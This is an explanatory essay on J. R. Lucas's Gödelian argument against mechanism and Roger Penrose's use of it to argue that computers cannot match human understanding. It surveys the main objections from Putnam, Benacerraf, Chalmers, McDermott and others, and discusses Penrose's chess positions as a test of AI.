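# J. R. Lucas's Gödelian Argument in Debates over the Limits of AI

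## What is Lucas's argument, and what did he think it showed about machines?

The Gödelian argument against mechanism uses a theorem of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to conclude that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. Its best-known author is J. R. Lucas, a philosopher at Merton College, Oxford, who read it to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it in the journal *Philosophy* in 1961. Lucas died on 5 April 2020, according to *John Lucas*, Swinburne's (2022) memoir for the British Academy. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than two years later, so the people who now apply the argument to chatbots are extending it without his involvement.

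Lucas argued against mechanism, the thesis that some machine could fully model a human mind. He cared about it mainly because of free will. In *A Simple Exposition of Gödel's Theorem* (2003), he recalls that when he was seventeen, he heard a schoolmate argue that people are nothing but chemistry. Lucas wondered how a speaker could claim to have reason on his side if chemistry determines everything he says. He wanted a version of this objection that a hardened sceptic could not dismiss, and in 1957 he went to Princeton to learn the logic he needed for it.

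### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system F is a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences, called theorems, from them. "Mechanical" means that someone who doesn't understand the subject could check, line by line, whether a sequence of sentences is a proof. The standard example for arithmetic is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms govern zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include a principle of induction, by which every number has a property if zero has it and if, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Most textbook number theory follows from these axioms.

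A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence and cannot be used to tell which ones are true. A system is sound if it proves only true sentences. For arithmetic, soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove false sentences about numbers.

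Gödel found a way to make arithmetic refer to its own proofs. In Lucas's example, each logical symbol has a number, so the formula "(p or p) implies p" becomes the sequence 4, 7, 6, 7, 5, 8, 7. Raising the odd primes in turn to those powers and multiplying the results gives 3⁴ × 5⁷ × 7⁶ × 11⁷ × 13⁵ × 17⁸ × 19⁷, a single enormous number that can be factorised to recover the formula. Whole proofs receive numbers in much the same way. "This sequence is a proof of that formula" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which can be defined, at great length, using only addition and multiplication.

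Gödel used this coding to build a sentence of arithmetic, the Gödel sentence G(F), that in effect means "this sentence is not provable in F". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against taking that gloss too literally. Strictly, F proves that G(F) holds if and only if F contains no proof of G(F), and the reasoning needs only this equivalence.

Suppose PA proved G(PA). The proof would have a code number, and PA could confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of G(PA). PA would therefore also prove "G(PA) is provable" and so, by the equivalence, the negation of G(PA). A consistent system cannot prove both a sentence and its negation, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove G(PA). In that case G(PA) is true, because it states that PA does not prove it. The same reasoning works for every consistent formal system that includes a modest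 amount of arithmetic, and this is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

G(PA) is unprovable in PA, but a system that has G(PA) as an extra axiom proves it in one line, so the theorem does not show, as people often think, that some truths are beyond all proof. The theorem also assumes that PA is consistent. The reasoning of the last paragraph can be carried out inside PA itself, so PA proves "if Con(PA), then G(PA)", where Con(PA) is the arithmetical sentence that says PA is consistent. If PA could also prove Con(PA), it could prove G(PA), which it cannot do if it is consistent. The second incompleteness theorem states the general result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. The theorem does not rule out consistency proofs from outside the system, and Gerhard Gentzen gave one for PA in 1936, using a form of induction that extends further into the infinite than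 PA's own.

### The argument of 1961

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) uses "machine" to mean a device that carries out operations according to a definite set of rules.

1. A machine is a formal system in physical form. It has finitely many parts, and so a definite number of built-in assumptions and of types of operation. Write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, and the result is a formal system F.
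2. A record of the machine's run is then a proof in F, and the sentences that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of F.
3. A model of the mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, because minds can. If the machine is also consistent, Gödel's theorem applies, and the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind. Nothing in the argument depended on which machine it was, so no machine is.

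A computer can be programmed to list the theorems of PA, one after another, forever. It will eventually print that there are infinitely many primes, and also "if Con(PA), then G(PA)", but it will never print G(PA). A student who has worked through Gödel's proof, and who takes the axioms of PA to be true of the ordinary numbers, will readily assert G(PA). The student differs from the program in being confident that PA is consistent, and most of the argument's critics, starting with Hilary Putnam, have directed their objections to step 4 at this confidence.

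Step 1 also covers machines that are partly random. Lucas expected the objection that brains are partly random, so he allowed the machine a randomising device, such as one driven by the decay of radium atoms. The device may determine which theorem the machine tries to prove, or by what method, but it may not let the machine "prove" something by an invalid step. Everything the machine could print on any run is therefore still a theorem of one system F, and the machine still cannot prove G(F). For this argument, Lucas had to assume that a machine's rules, and not merely its usual behaviour, keep it from contradiction.

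### A game with two players

Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by putting forward any definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then looks for something that a mind can do and the machine cannot. If he finds it, the mechanist may revise the design, and Lucas may look again. The mechanist wins by producing a machine for which Lucas can find no such failing. Lucas holds that Gödel's theorem guarantees that every machine will have one. Alan Turing had pointed out in 1950 that each such victory is over only one machine. This did not trouble Lucas, because a mechanist needs one particular machine that does everything a mind does.

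Lucas's argument is more a way to refute each machine a mechanist proposes than a single proof. In a 1990 talk, published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas separates two parts of it. The first is a "hard negative argument" against the machine proposed, and the mechanist has to accept this argument by his own standards. The second, which Lucas calls "hand-waving", is the claim that a similar argument can always be found against the next machine.

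Swinburne thinks that a recipe of this kind supports a weak form of anti-mechanism, on which we cannot *know* of any program that it generates everything some human can know. The strong form says that no such program exists. Swinburne denies that Lucas established this, because beating every machine that a mechanist puts forward leaves infinitely many that nobody has put forward. This seems right. Lucas wins only after somebody has named a machine and vouched for it, and a mind might be a machine that no one is in a position to name. Lucas wanted the strong conclusion, and his use of the argument in the free-will debate needs it, since determinism could be true of a brain whose program nobody ever writes down.

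### The machine that adds its own Gödel sentences

Most people who meet the argument think of the same repair. If the machine lacks G(PA), put it in.

The enlarged system, PA₁, has G(PA) as an axiom, so it can prove that sentence. But G(PA) is about provability in PA, and PA₁ has more proofs than PA. Applying Gödel's construction to PA₁ yields a new sentence, G(PA₁), which PA₁ cannot prove if it is consistent. Adding G(PA₁) as an axiom gives PA₂, which cannot prove G(PA₂) if it is consistent, and the same thing happens each time the step is repeated.

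A cleverer mechanist builds in a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences without end. Lucas discussed such a rule in the original paper and called it a "Goedelizing operator". The machine now has G(PA), G(PA₁), G(PA₂) and so on. But the rule that generates these sentences has to be finite for an engineer to build it in, so the whole collection is still one formal system. Call it PAω, after omega, the first ordinal number beyond all the finite ones. PAω has its own Gödel sentence, which is not on the infinite list. Adding that sentence leads to stage ω + 1, which has a Gödel sentence too, and so on. Lucas is right about the mathematics here. Logicians call PA essentially incomplete, which means that every consistent extension of it that is still a formal system has a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove.

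The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed a looser kind of machine that adopts unproved conjectures as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answers that such a machine might choose the wrong conjecture. If PA is consistent and the machine adopts the *negation* of G(PA), it will never reach a contradiction, so it will never drop this falsehood about the numbers. This is the standard example of a system that is consistent but not sound. To avoid such mistakes, the machine needs rules for choosing its conjectures, but those rules make it a formal system again. Lucas concedes that he cannot outwit a machine that chooses at random, but he doubts that anyone would consider it intelligent.

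A mechanist can go beyond ω + 1 by inventing operators that add infinite runs of Gödel sentences at once, each of which needs a name for a new and larger ordinal. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no program can name all the ordinals in question. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), inferred that a human being would at some stage run out of names too. Lucas replies that Hofstadter puts the burden on the wrong side, because the mechanist must devise the next operator and the mind only has to go one step beyond whatever the mechanist has built.

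That is a fair account of the rules of the game, but it makes the mind's part sound easier than it is. A computer can write down the next Gödel sentence from a description of the system. The hard part is judging whether the system reached so far is consistent, since otherwise there is no reason to believe the sentence, and this gets harder as the systems grow stranger. In *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), the text of a talk from 1996, Lucas says that people will manage by ingenuity, having "got the hang" of it, and that they need no rule. He may be right, but this half of the argument is not rigorous, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that human ingenuity is unlimited.

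### What counts as a machine

Lucas concluded that a mind and a machine are not the same thing, which is a narrower claim than his argument's reputation suggests. He thought one difference, however trivial, was enough to show this. He wrote in 1961 that machines already produced many truths of arithmetic far better than people do, and that a machine might come to surpass the mind in nearly every respect. He admitted that the question that defeats the machine is a niggling one. He also held that engineers could build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, but never one machine to simulate every piece. He pointed out that these claims are consistent, just as for any number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others.

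Near the end of the paper, Lucas also conceded a further point to Turing, who had suggested that machines might change in kind above some level of complexity, as a nuclear pile does at critical mass. Lucas agreed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might start doing intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it, and might even get its Gödel question right. But he argued that it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", a phrase he borrowed from British statutes. Its builders would have created a mind, and people could then bring minds into the world either by having children or by building them with valves and relays.

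If anything that passes the test no longer counts as a machine, then "no machine can pass the test" is true by definition. Lucas partly concedes this, remarking that his thesis becomes "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery". The issue came up again at Edinburgh in the early 1970s, in the discussion after his lecture *The Autonomy of Mind*. The philosopher Anthony Kenny observed that nothing in the argument ruled out a rational being that worked electronically. Lucas agreed, saying that the argument was purely logical and had "got nothing to do with the hardware". Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI, replied that computer hardware is deterministic, at least in principle, so on Lucas's view a rational being could not be made of it. Lucas accepted this too, because he thought he could apply his argument to anything that operates deterministically.

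The second answer shows that Lucas's definition of "machine" has consequences for his thesis. The definition covers anything whose parts behave as their construction and initial state dictate, or else choose at random among fixed options. A program on an ordinary digital computer meets that description however large or complex it grows, and however much it surprises its programmers. So the thesis is a matter of definition only for artefacts in general, because Lucas is free to call a successful one a mind. It also makes a substantive claim, which could be false, that no program of any size does everything a human mind can do.

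Lucas's concession to artificial minds is therefore smaller than it sounds. In a 1996 talk he reminds AI researchers that he had always allowed for "something of silicon with a mind of its own", and he does not dispute their protest that their neural networks are not Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. He later told an interviewer, in Simply Charly's *A Strange Piece of Work*, that the field had largely conceded his point and was now "dreaming up" systems of some other kind. But a neural network that runs on a digital computer is a program, and a Turing machine could carry out every step of it. In the 1996 talk Lucas also quotes a commentator who says that no known physical process would yield a device computationally more powerful than a Turing machine. So on Lucas's terms, a silicon mind would have to work in a way that no program can describe, and nobody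 knows how to build one that does.

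## How is the argument used to set a limit on AI?

Lucas was mainly interested in free will, and a single difference between minds and machines, however trivial, was enough for him. Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician and physicist, wanted a stronger result. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he used Gödel's theorem to argue that ordinary computers will never have human intelligence, whatever programs people write for them.

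### What Penrose added

Penrose begins with the same Gödelian step as Lucas but goes further. He concludes that mathematical understanding is non-computable, which means that no program could reproduce it, however much time and memory it had. He adds that understanding requires consciousness, so on his view computers lack something much more general than skill in logic.

Penrose also needs a physical explanation, because brains are physical objects. As far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time and memory can simulate the established laws of physics, including quantum mechanics, to any desired accuracy. If the brain obeyed only those laws, a computer could simulate it, and mathematical understanding would be computable. Penrose accepts that physics must therefore include a process that no computer can simulate and that physicists have not yet found. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart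 Hameroff have proposed that this process is a special kind of collapse of quantum states, and that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, organise these collapses into moments of awareness. According to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*, the proposal depends on a theory of quantum gravity that Penrose regards as undiscovered.

You On AI's *Roger Penrose* describes how Penrose sorted the possible views on minds and computation into four, labelled A to D. On view A, all thinking is computation, and a computer running the right program would be conscious. On view B, a computer could simulate everything a brain does without being conscious. On view C, which Penrose holds, the brain does something that no computer can even simulate, though science can in principle explain it. On view D, science cannot explain consciousness at all. Someone who holds B can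 expect computers to do everything that people do, without being conscious. Because Penrose holds C instead, his theory of consciousness also predicts a limit on what AI can do. An older Plus Magazine article, based on an interview with him, spells out the prediction that an intelligent computer, let alone a conscious one, is unattainable from the start.

### What he says about current AI

Penrose applied the argument to current AI in a 22 February 2025 interview with the video channel This Is World. According to TubeGraph, which publishes machine-made summaries of videos, he reasoned that an AI system works by rules and cannot get beyond them, because that would require understanding why the rules are true. In his view, understanding requires awareness, and awareness depends on physics that no computer can calculate. He therefore thinks "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name and prefers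 "artificial cleverness". He compares AI to mathematics students who are good at repeating what they have learned but have never understood it.

Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"* quotes Penrose as saying that AI devices will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas". The headline writer took this to mean that an AI system could become conscious by developing its own ideas. Given the rest of Penrose's view, he more likely meant that engineers would have to build machines on new physical principles.

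The comparison with students implies that an AI system could perform well without understanding. A student who has memorised enough methods can get full marks in an examination, and an examiner who sees only the answers may never find out that the student doesn't understand them. Whether a system understands is therefore a separate question from whether its answers must eventually reveal a lack of understanding.

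### Three conclusions

In *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarizes Penrose's reasoning as going in one step from the premise that the mind can do something no present-day computer can to the conclusion that consciousness cannot be reducible to computation. Popular versions often add a prediction about what AI will be able to achieve, which needs different premises.

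Lucas's conclusion that no machine is identical to a mind needs only the Gödelian argument. Showing that no machine understands anything, or that none is conscious, requires further premises. Even if people understand mathematics by a non-computable process, a computer might understand some things in another way, unless all understanding depends on that process. If understanding requires consciousness, as Penrose says, then a computer without consciousness understands nothing. But a computer that understands nothing could still be conscious, just as a dog is presumably conscious even though it can't follow a proof. To rule this out, Penrose also needs the claim that consciousness involves the non-computable process wherever it occurs. He gets this claim from his physics, not from Gödel's theorem.

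The claim that no machine can match human performance is about results, so it requires some intellectual task that people can do and no program can do by any method. Calling human understanding non-computable does not identify such a task. In a 2020 talk, Penrose discussed polyominoes, which are flat shapes made of equal squares joined at their edges. No program can determine, for every set of polyominoes, whether copies of them could cover an infinite plane without gaps. Penrose showed a set of three for which he knew the answer. The critical essay *Roger Penrose AI skepticism* (2021) points out that a program could find the pattern for that set too, and that there is no reason to think Penrose could settle every set.

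The same essay contains a one-line program that prints a declaration of complete confidence in the Gödel sentence of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Penrose could fairly answer that the programmer did the thinking, but someone who judges only by output has no reason to give the program a lower score. More generally, people answer only a finite number of questions, and for any finite list of answers there is a program that prints it. Non-computability alone therefore cannot rule out AI matching people. This does not show that AI will match them, because perhaps nobody knows how to write that program in advance.

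Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. This definition concerns performance, so a system could meet it without being identical to a mind or having any inner life. The argument therefore bears on whether AGI is possible only if it shows that machines cannot match human performance. Gödel's theorem supports this conclusion less than the others drawn from it. Lucas did not draw it himself, and he conceded that machines might surpass minds in nearly every respect.

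A classification published in November 2025 helps show how the Gödelian argument connects performance and consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious. They give each objection a level, adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr, and a degree of force. At level 1, the objection is that computers cannot turn inputs into the right outputs; at level 2, that they use the wrong kind of procedure; and at level 3, that they have the wrong physical make-up. If an objection of degree 1 is right, computation is not what makes a system conscious, but digital consciousness is still possible. If an objection of degree 2 is right, digital consciousness is improbable in practice, and if one of degree 3 is right, it is impossible.

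Campero and colleagues put the Gödelian objection at level 1 and degree 3, the strongest degree. Level 1 objections claim that computers lack some problem-solving ability, so the Gödelian objection would lose its premise if computers turned out to have every such ability that people have. The eleven objections at levels 2 and 3 could still be true even if a computer behaved exactly like a person. Supporters of integrated information theory, for instance, hold that two devices can produce the same outputs from the same inputs while only one of them is conscious.

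Campero and colleagues list Penrose's quantum proposal separately, at level 3. They give it degree 1 if quantum computing counts as digital, and probably degree 3 if it does not. Degree 3 seems closer to Penrose's view, since he requires a process that no classical or quantum computer could simulate.

### Penrose's chess positions

Penrose has used chess to argue that a lack of understanding shows in performance. In a 2019 talk, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, he used examples from chess and mathematics to dispute the view that computers may soon exceed the mental capacities of any human.

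Penrose's best-known chess position appeared in March 2017, at the launch of the Penrose Institute. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but only the bishops can move, and all three are confined to dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares and leaving the pawns alone. According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), the institute said that a computer's search would need more than all the computing power on the planet, while an average player should see the draw. It hoped to scan the brains of the quickest solvers to capture the moment of insight. Penrose told *The Telegraph*, in remarks that GE repeated, that the human mind achieves things that even the most powerful supercomputer cannot.

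Chess engines, which search ahead and score positions, did misjudge this position. Fritz 13 put Black almost 32 pawns ahead. Stockfish 8 still had Black ahead by 28 after five minutes, as Chess.com reported in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* But Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, replied that engines playing White would still hold the draw. With Black, they keep moving the bishops until their search reaches a draw under the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Penrose later granted that the programs "played correctly and achieved a draw", but maintained that they do not understand the position, in an explanation reprinted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020).

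In other positions, the engine loses because of the misjudgement. Friedel offered a study he had published in 1992, in which White can draw only by sacrificing still more material, and engines choose the wrong plan and lose. One of the positions in Penrose's 2020 talk is also drawn, but unless Stockfish runs for a very long time, it is likely to give up a bishop to avoid the draw, which lets White win. These are real failures at tasks a decent human player finds easy.

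Critics blame the particular chess programs. H. G. Muller, in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, thinks an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist's circuit board with a very small processor, could probably solve the 2017 position with suitable programming. *Roger Penrose AI skepticism* suggests that the engines' programmers never bothered to handle pieces trapped behind their own pawns, because this rarely happens in real games.

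In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns chess by playing against itself, on 53 positions of this kind. The set included two positions by Penrose, variations on both, and other blocked positions. The program had to judge whether each was a win, a draw or a loss. A quickly trained version got 3.64% right. When the researchers let it start half of its practice games from hard puzzle positions, including these 53, without giving it the solutions, its score rose to 96.23%.

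AlphaZero is a computer program, so this result shows that a program can judge Penrose's positions correctly. Another of the researchers' experiments gives Penrose more support. When AlphaZero had practised on 36 of the positions but not on the other 17, which were the 2017 position and its variations, it judged only 11.76% of those 17 correctly. A person who has understood one blocked position usually recognises the next, but AlphaZero had apparently not learned the idea in a general way. Conventional engines also had trouble. Stockfish 15, given twenty minutes per move, judged 56.6% of the full set correctly.

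Penrose was therefore right that these programs lacked something that human players have. Zahavy and colleagues attribute the failures to too little exploration and poor generalisation to unfamiliar positions, both familiar problems in AI, and add that nothing about the puzzles is incomputable. No chess puzzle could be, because chess is a finite game and a program with enough time and memory could work out the correct result of every position.

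### A case against AGI without Gödel

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue, without appealing to Gödel, that AGI is impossible. They hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour is non-ergodic, which means that what happens along one history need not match the average over all possible histories. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, yet a typical player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round. Machine learning relies on new situations resembling the training data, so they conclude that no trained system will handle open-ended situations as people do. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations and measurements needed to compute a brain's workings, not that those workings would be uncomputable if someone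 knew them. This is a serious objection to copying a brain, but AGI does not require a copy. They also say that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, so a physical system can evidently cope without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings. They predict that AI will fail on sequences absent from its training material, which is hard to reconcile with the new theorems that AI systems proved in 2026.

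### Gödel and the danger from AI

In *Gödel's Theorem Says Intelligence ≠ Power* (2025), a debate recorded in August 2023, Alexander Campbell, the founder of a data company, argues that Gödel's theorem ensures AI cannot get too powerful. If he were right, people who fear AI would have one reason to fear it less. But his conclusion would follow only if power depended on proving the particular sentences that a formal system cannot prove, and governments and companies have become powerful without proving any of them.

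Campbell's opponent was Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and believes that AGI could soon cause human extinction. On 10 March 2025, Shapira devoted an episode to Penrose's February interview. In the notes to Doom Debates' *Roger Penrose is WRONG about Gödel's Theorem and AI Consciousness* (2025), he calls Penrose's worldview "totally implausible". But his concern about AI does not depend on refuting that worldview. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, Shapira says he measures AI by the breadth and depth of its "optimization power", roughly how many domains it can operate in and how well it gets results in them.

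By that measure, a system can be dangerous because of what it does, whether or not it has a mind. A program that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same damage even if it doesn't know what a hospital is. Chess engines are a harmless example, since on Penrose's account they understand nothing, yet they have long been able to beat the best human players. If he is right that no computer is conscious, that matters for how people ought to treat AI systems, but it does not reduce the harm those systems could do.

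## Why do most AI researchers think the argument fails?

Experts who have written about the Gödelian argument report that most of their colleagues reject it. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, calls Penrose's case against AI incorrect "in my view and in most experts'". Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, describes rejection of Lucas's argument as the dominant view among mathematical logicians. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* more mildly describes it as still very controversial. These are informed impressions rather than surveys, and they mostly concern logicians. The evidence for AI researchers in particular is the replies that some of them have published, which repeat the logicians'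 objections and add others about how programs work.

People can reject the argument without believing that the mind is a machine. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says Penrose's reasoning does nothing to strengthen that opinion. Gödel himself was in a similar position.

### Human error and single victories

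Alan Turing discussed an early form of the argument in 1950, nine years before Lucas read his paper at Oxford. Turing granted that a person who catches a machine giving a wrong answer has beaten it, but he attached little importance to beating one machine, since people often give wrong answers too.

Lucas answers that one difference between a mind and a machine is enough. This works if the question is whether the mind is identical to that particular machine. It is less helpful to Penrose, who treats the difference as a sign that the machine does not understand.

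In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he is consistent, the sentence is true, but only other people can consistently say so. Nobody would conclude that those people understand more than Lucas does. A person can be unable to assert a sentence consistently because of how it refers to them, rather than because they lack understanding.

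### Knowing that a system is consistent

Hilary Putnam raised the most influential objection when Lucas first tried the argument on him. Gödel's proof lets a person conclude "if PA is consistent, then G(PA)", but PA proves that sentence too. To conclude G(PA) itself, the person has to know that PA is consistent, which Gödel's proof does not show.

Most people who are confident that PA is consistent reason, roughly, that its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so it cannot prove 0 = 1. A computer can carry out the same reasoning in a stronger system, such as the standard set theory ZF. ZF proves that the set of all natural numbers exists, defines truth for arithmetical sentences, and proves that PA's axioms are true. It therefore proves Con(PA), and G(PA) follows. A program that lists the theorems of ZF will eventually print G(PA) without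 any human insight. If ZF is consistent, the program will never print G(ZF). But a person asserting G(ZF) needs a reason to believe that ZF is consistent, and repeating Gödel's proof does not provide one.

Such a question can be hard to answer, as it was for NF, another set theory, which Willard Van Orman Quine proposed in 1937. Anyone with enough patience could write down NF's Gödel sentence, but for decades logicians did not know whether NF was consistent. Krajewski uses NF to show that "standing outside the system", as Lucas put it, gives people no special insight into the truth. Randall Holmes eventually settled the question with a long technical proof, which he and Sky Wilshaw verified in 2024 using Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formally written proof).

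Lucas has two answers. The first is that people can prove a system consistent by methods outside the system, as Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic (PA). The second is that the mechanist must vouch for the machine's consistency before anyone need take it seriously as a model of a mind. Lucas asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and therefore cannot be a model of a mind. If it cannot, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and so its Gödel sentence is true.

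Both inferences are valid, but an honest mechanist may have to answer "I don't know". No program can list all the consistent machines without including some inconsistent ones. As Krajewski points out, a mechanist who could always answer correctly would already have a non-mechanical ability, which is what Lucas set out to prove. A program could also ask Lucas's question and draw the same conclusions from the reply. Lucas would say, correctly, that a machine which accepts the mechanist's assurance about itself has become a different machine, but then he is comparing a person who has the assurance with a machine that lacks it.

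Good behaviour would not prove that a machine as complicated as a mind is consistent either. Rucker compares it to sharing an office with someone for fifteen years. You may grow confident that your colleague is consistent, and then one day he starts saying completely insane things.

### Could people be inconsistent?

Lucas's argument also requires people to be consistent. He admits that they contradict themselves, but he calls these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies", because people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. He thinks an inconsistent machine would assert both sides of a contradiction, and anything else as well. He also suggests that people may have to assume their own consistency to think at all. Even if they do, the assumption could still be false.

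The AI researcher McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, agrees with Penrose that human mathematicians do not use a procedure they can know to be sound. But he calls this conclusion "correct but harmless to AI research", because researchers could still write programs that are as good as mathematicians and just as fallible. As an example of this fallibility, he cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890. McDermott sees no reason to think that any other period is free of such errors.

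McDermott also denies that a program that contradicts itself must assert everything. He describes one that answers "False" to "The earth is flat" and "True" to "The earth is not flat", but prints "P and not-P" when given any other sentence P. The computer follows its instructions perfectly even though the program contradicts itself. A programmer doesn't have to make a program draw every conclusion that follows from a contradiction.

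Lucas could answer that only the beliefs people hold after correcting their mistakes matter. But a program that models people who change their minds would have to retract some of its earlier statements, and Putnam pointed out in 1995 that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs of this kind. The sentences that such a program keeps permanently need not be the theorems of any formal system, since an observer may never be able to tell that it has finished revising.

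Krajewski rejects Lucas's argument but finds it very implausible that people are hopelessly inconsistent. He seems right, but Putnam's main objection does not depend on people being inconsistent, because they could be consistent and still be unable to prove it.

### Benacerraf and Gödel's either-or

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas had shown at most that if he is a machine, he cannot know which one. A person needs a machine's program to write its Gödel sentence, and needs to understand the program well enough to see that it is consistent to have grounds for asserting the sentence. A human mind's program might be far too complicated for a person to understand that well.

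Lucas replies that it must be possible in principle to know which machine is supposed to represent him. If the printout of its program is hard to read, other mathematicians and computers can help him. But even a complete printout may not be enough, because programmers often have the full text of a large program without knowing everything it will do.

Penrose thought that a hidden mathematical algorithm "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about", since mathematicians build their proofs from simple and obvious steps. This reasonably describes the methods they consciously use, but it does not rule out an unknown process in the brain that makes those steps seem obvious. Krajewski illustrates the possibility with Luke, a robot descended from many generations of robots evolving on the Moon, who happens to have exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Nobody designed or understands Luke's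 program. Lucas could say that Luke's Gödel sentence is true if Luke is consistent, and Luke could say the same about Lucas.

Gödel had reached a similar conclusion in a lecture on 26 December 1951. Suppose a machine produces exactly the arithmetical sentences that people could ever prove. Gödel took it for granted that people are fundamentally consistent, so the machine is too. The arithmetical sentence stating that the machine is consistent is then true, but the machine cannot produce it, so no person could ever prove it. That sentence can be written as the claim that a particular Diophantine equation, a polynomial equation to be solved in whole numbers, has no solution. So either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are Diophantine problems that no human proof could settle, or both.

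Gödel believed that people can in principle settle every mathematical problem, and so he concluded that the mind is not a machine. Lucas therefore counts him as an ally, but Gödel did not think that his own theorem proved this conclusion. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, although they could not prove that it was equivalent. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who cautioned that it is not obvious what it would mean for a mind to be a Turing machine.

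### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to show that a person could know a system to be sound without understanding its details. The philosopher David Chalmers extracted the argument from the book in a 1995 review. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose I know that my mathematical reasoning is captured by a formal system F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound.
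3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". By supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. F′ is therefore consistent, and I can conclude that G(F′) is true.
5. I reached this conclusion using only my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F. So F′ should be able to reach it as well, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to every formal system.

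The second step is the new one. If a huge, unreadable printout describes me and I know that I am sound, then I know that the printout is sound and do not have to study it for contradictions.

Chalmers replied that the belief in one's own soundness already leads to a contradiction, whether or not the mind is a machine. Take a sentence G that is true if and only if I do not believe G. Assume that I believe whatever I have proved and whatever follows from my beliefs, and that when I believe something, I also believe that I believe it. If I believed G, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I do not believe it, because that follows from G, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. Now suppose I have proved that my beliefs are consistent. It follows that I do not believe G, which makes G true. But I have now proved G, so I do believe it, which is a contradiction.

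This reasoning does not involve a machine. The contradiction in Penrose's argument is therefore no reason to reject the supposition that I am F, because the contradiction remains without it. Chalmers concluded that people may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

Penrose answered that he could start from the weaker supposition that I *am* F, whether or not I know it, and avoid Chalmers's contradiction by considering only a simple kind of arithmetical sentence. Krajewski shows that this does not help. If I don't know that I am F, I can know that I am sound without knowing that F is sound, so I have no grounds for asserting F's Gödel sentence. He also reports that the philosopher Peter Koellner formalised the debate by adding a symbol for "is known" to arithmetic. In this setting, Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable, but Lucas's and Penrose's arguments both fail.

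McDermott's simpler objection to the second step is that if someone showed him a program and told him that it embodied him, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct. Penrose allows for ordinary slips and claims soundness only for what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true, but McDermott asks how anyone could identify these beliefs. Publication in a good journal does not guarantee that a result is true, as Kempe's proof shows, and neither does a great logician's confidence, since Gottlob Frege built his life's work on a system in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. Mathematicians have no doubt become more careful since then, as Penrose might say, but they can still be wrong.

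Penrose's book includes a story in which a robot mathematician follows this argument, refuses to give up its belief in its own infallibility, and goes mad. McDermott thinks the robot would do better to admit that it must occasionally make mistakes. This seems the right response for a person as well.

### McCarthy's imaginary program

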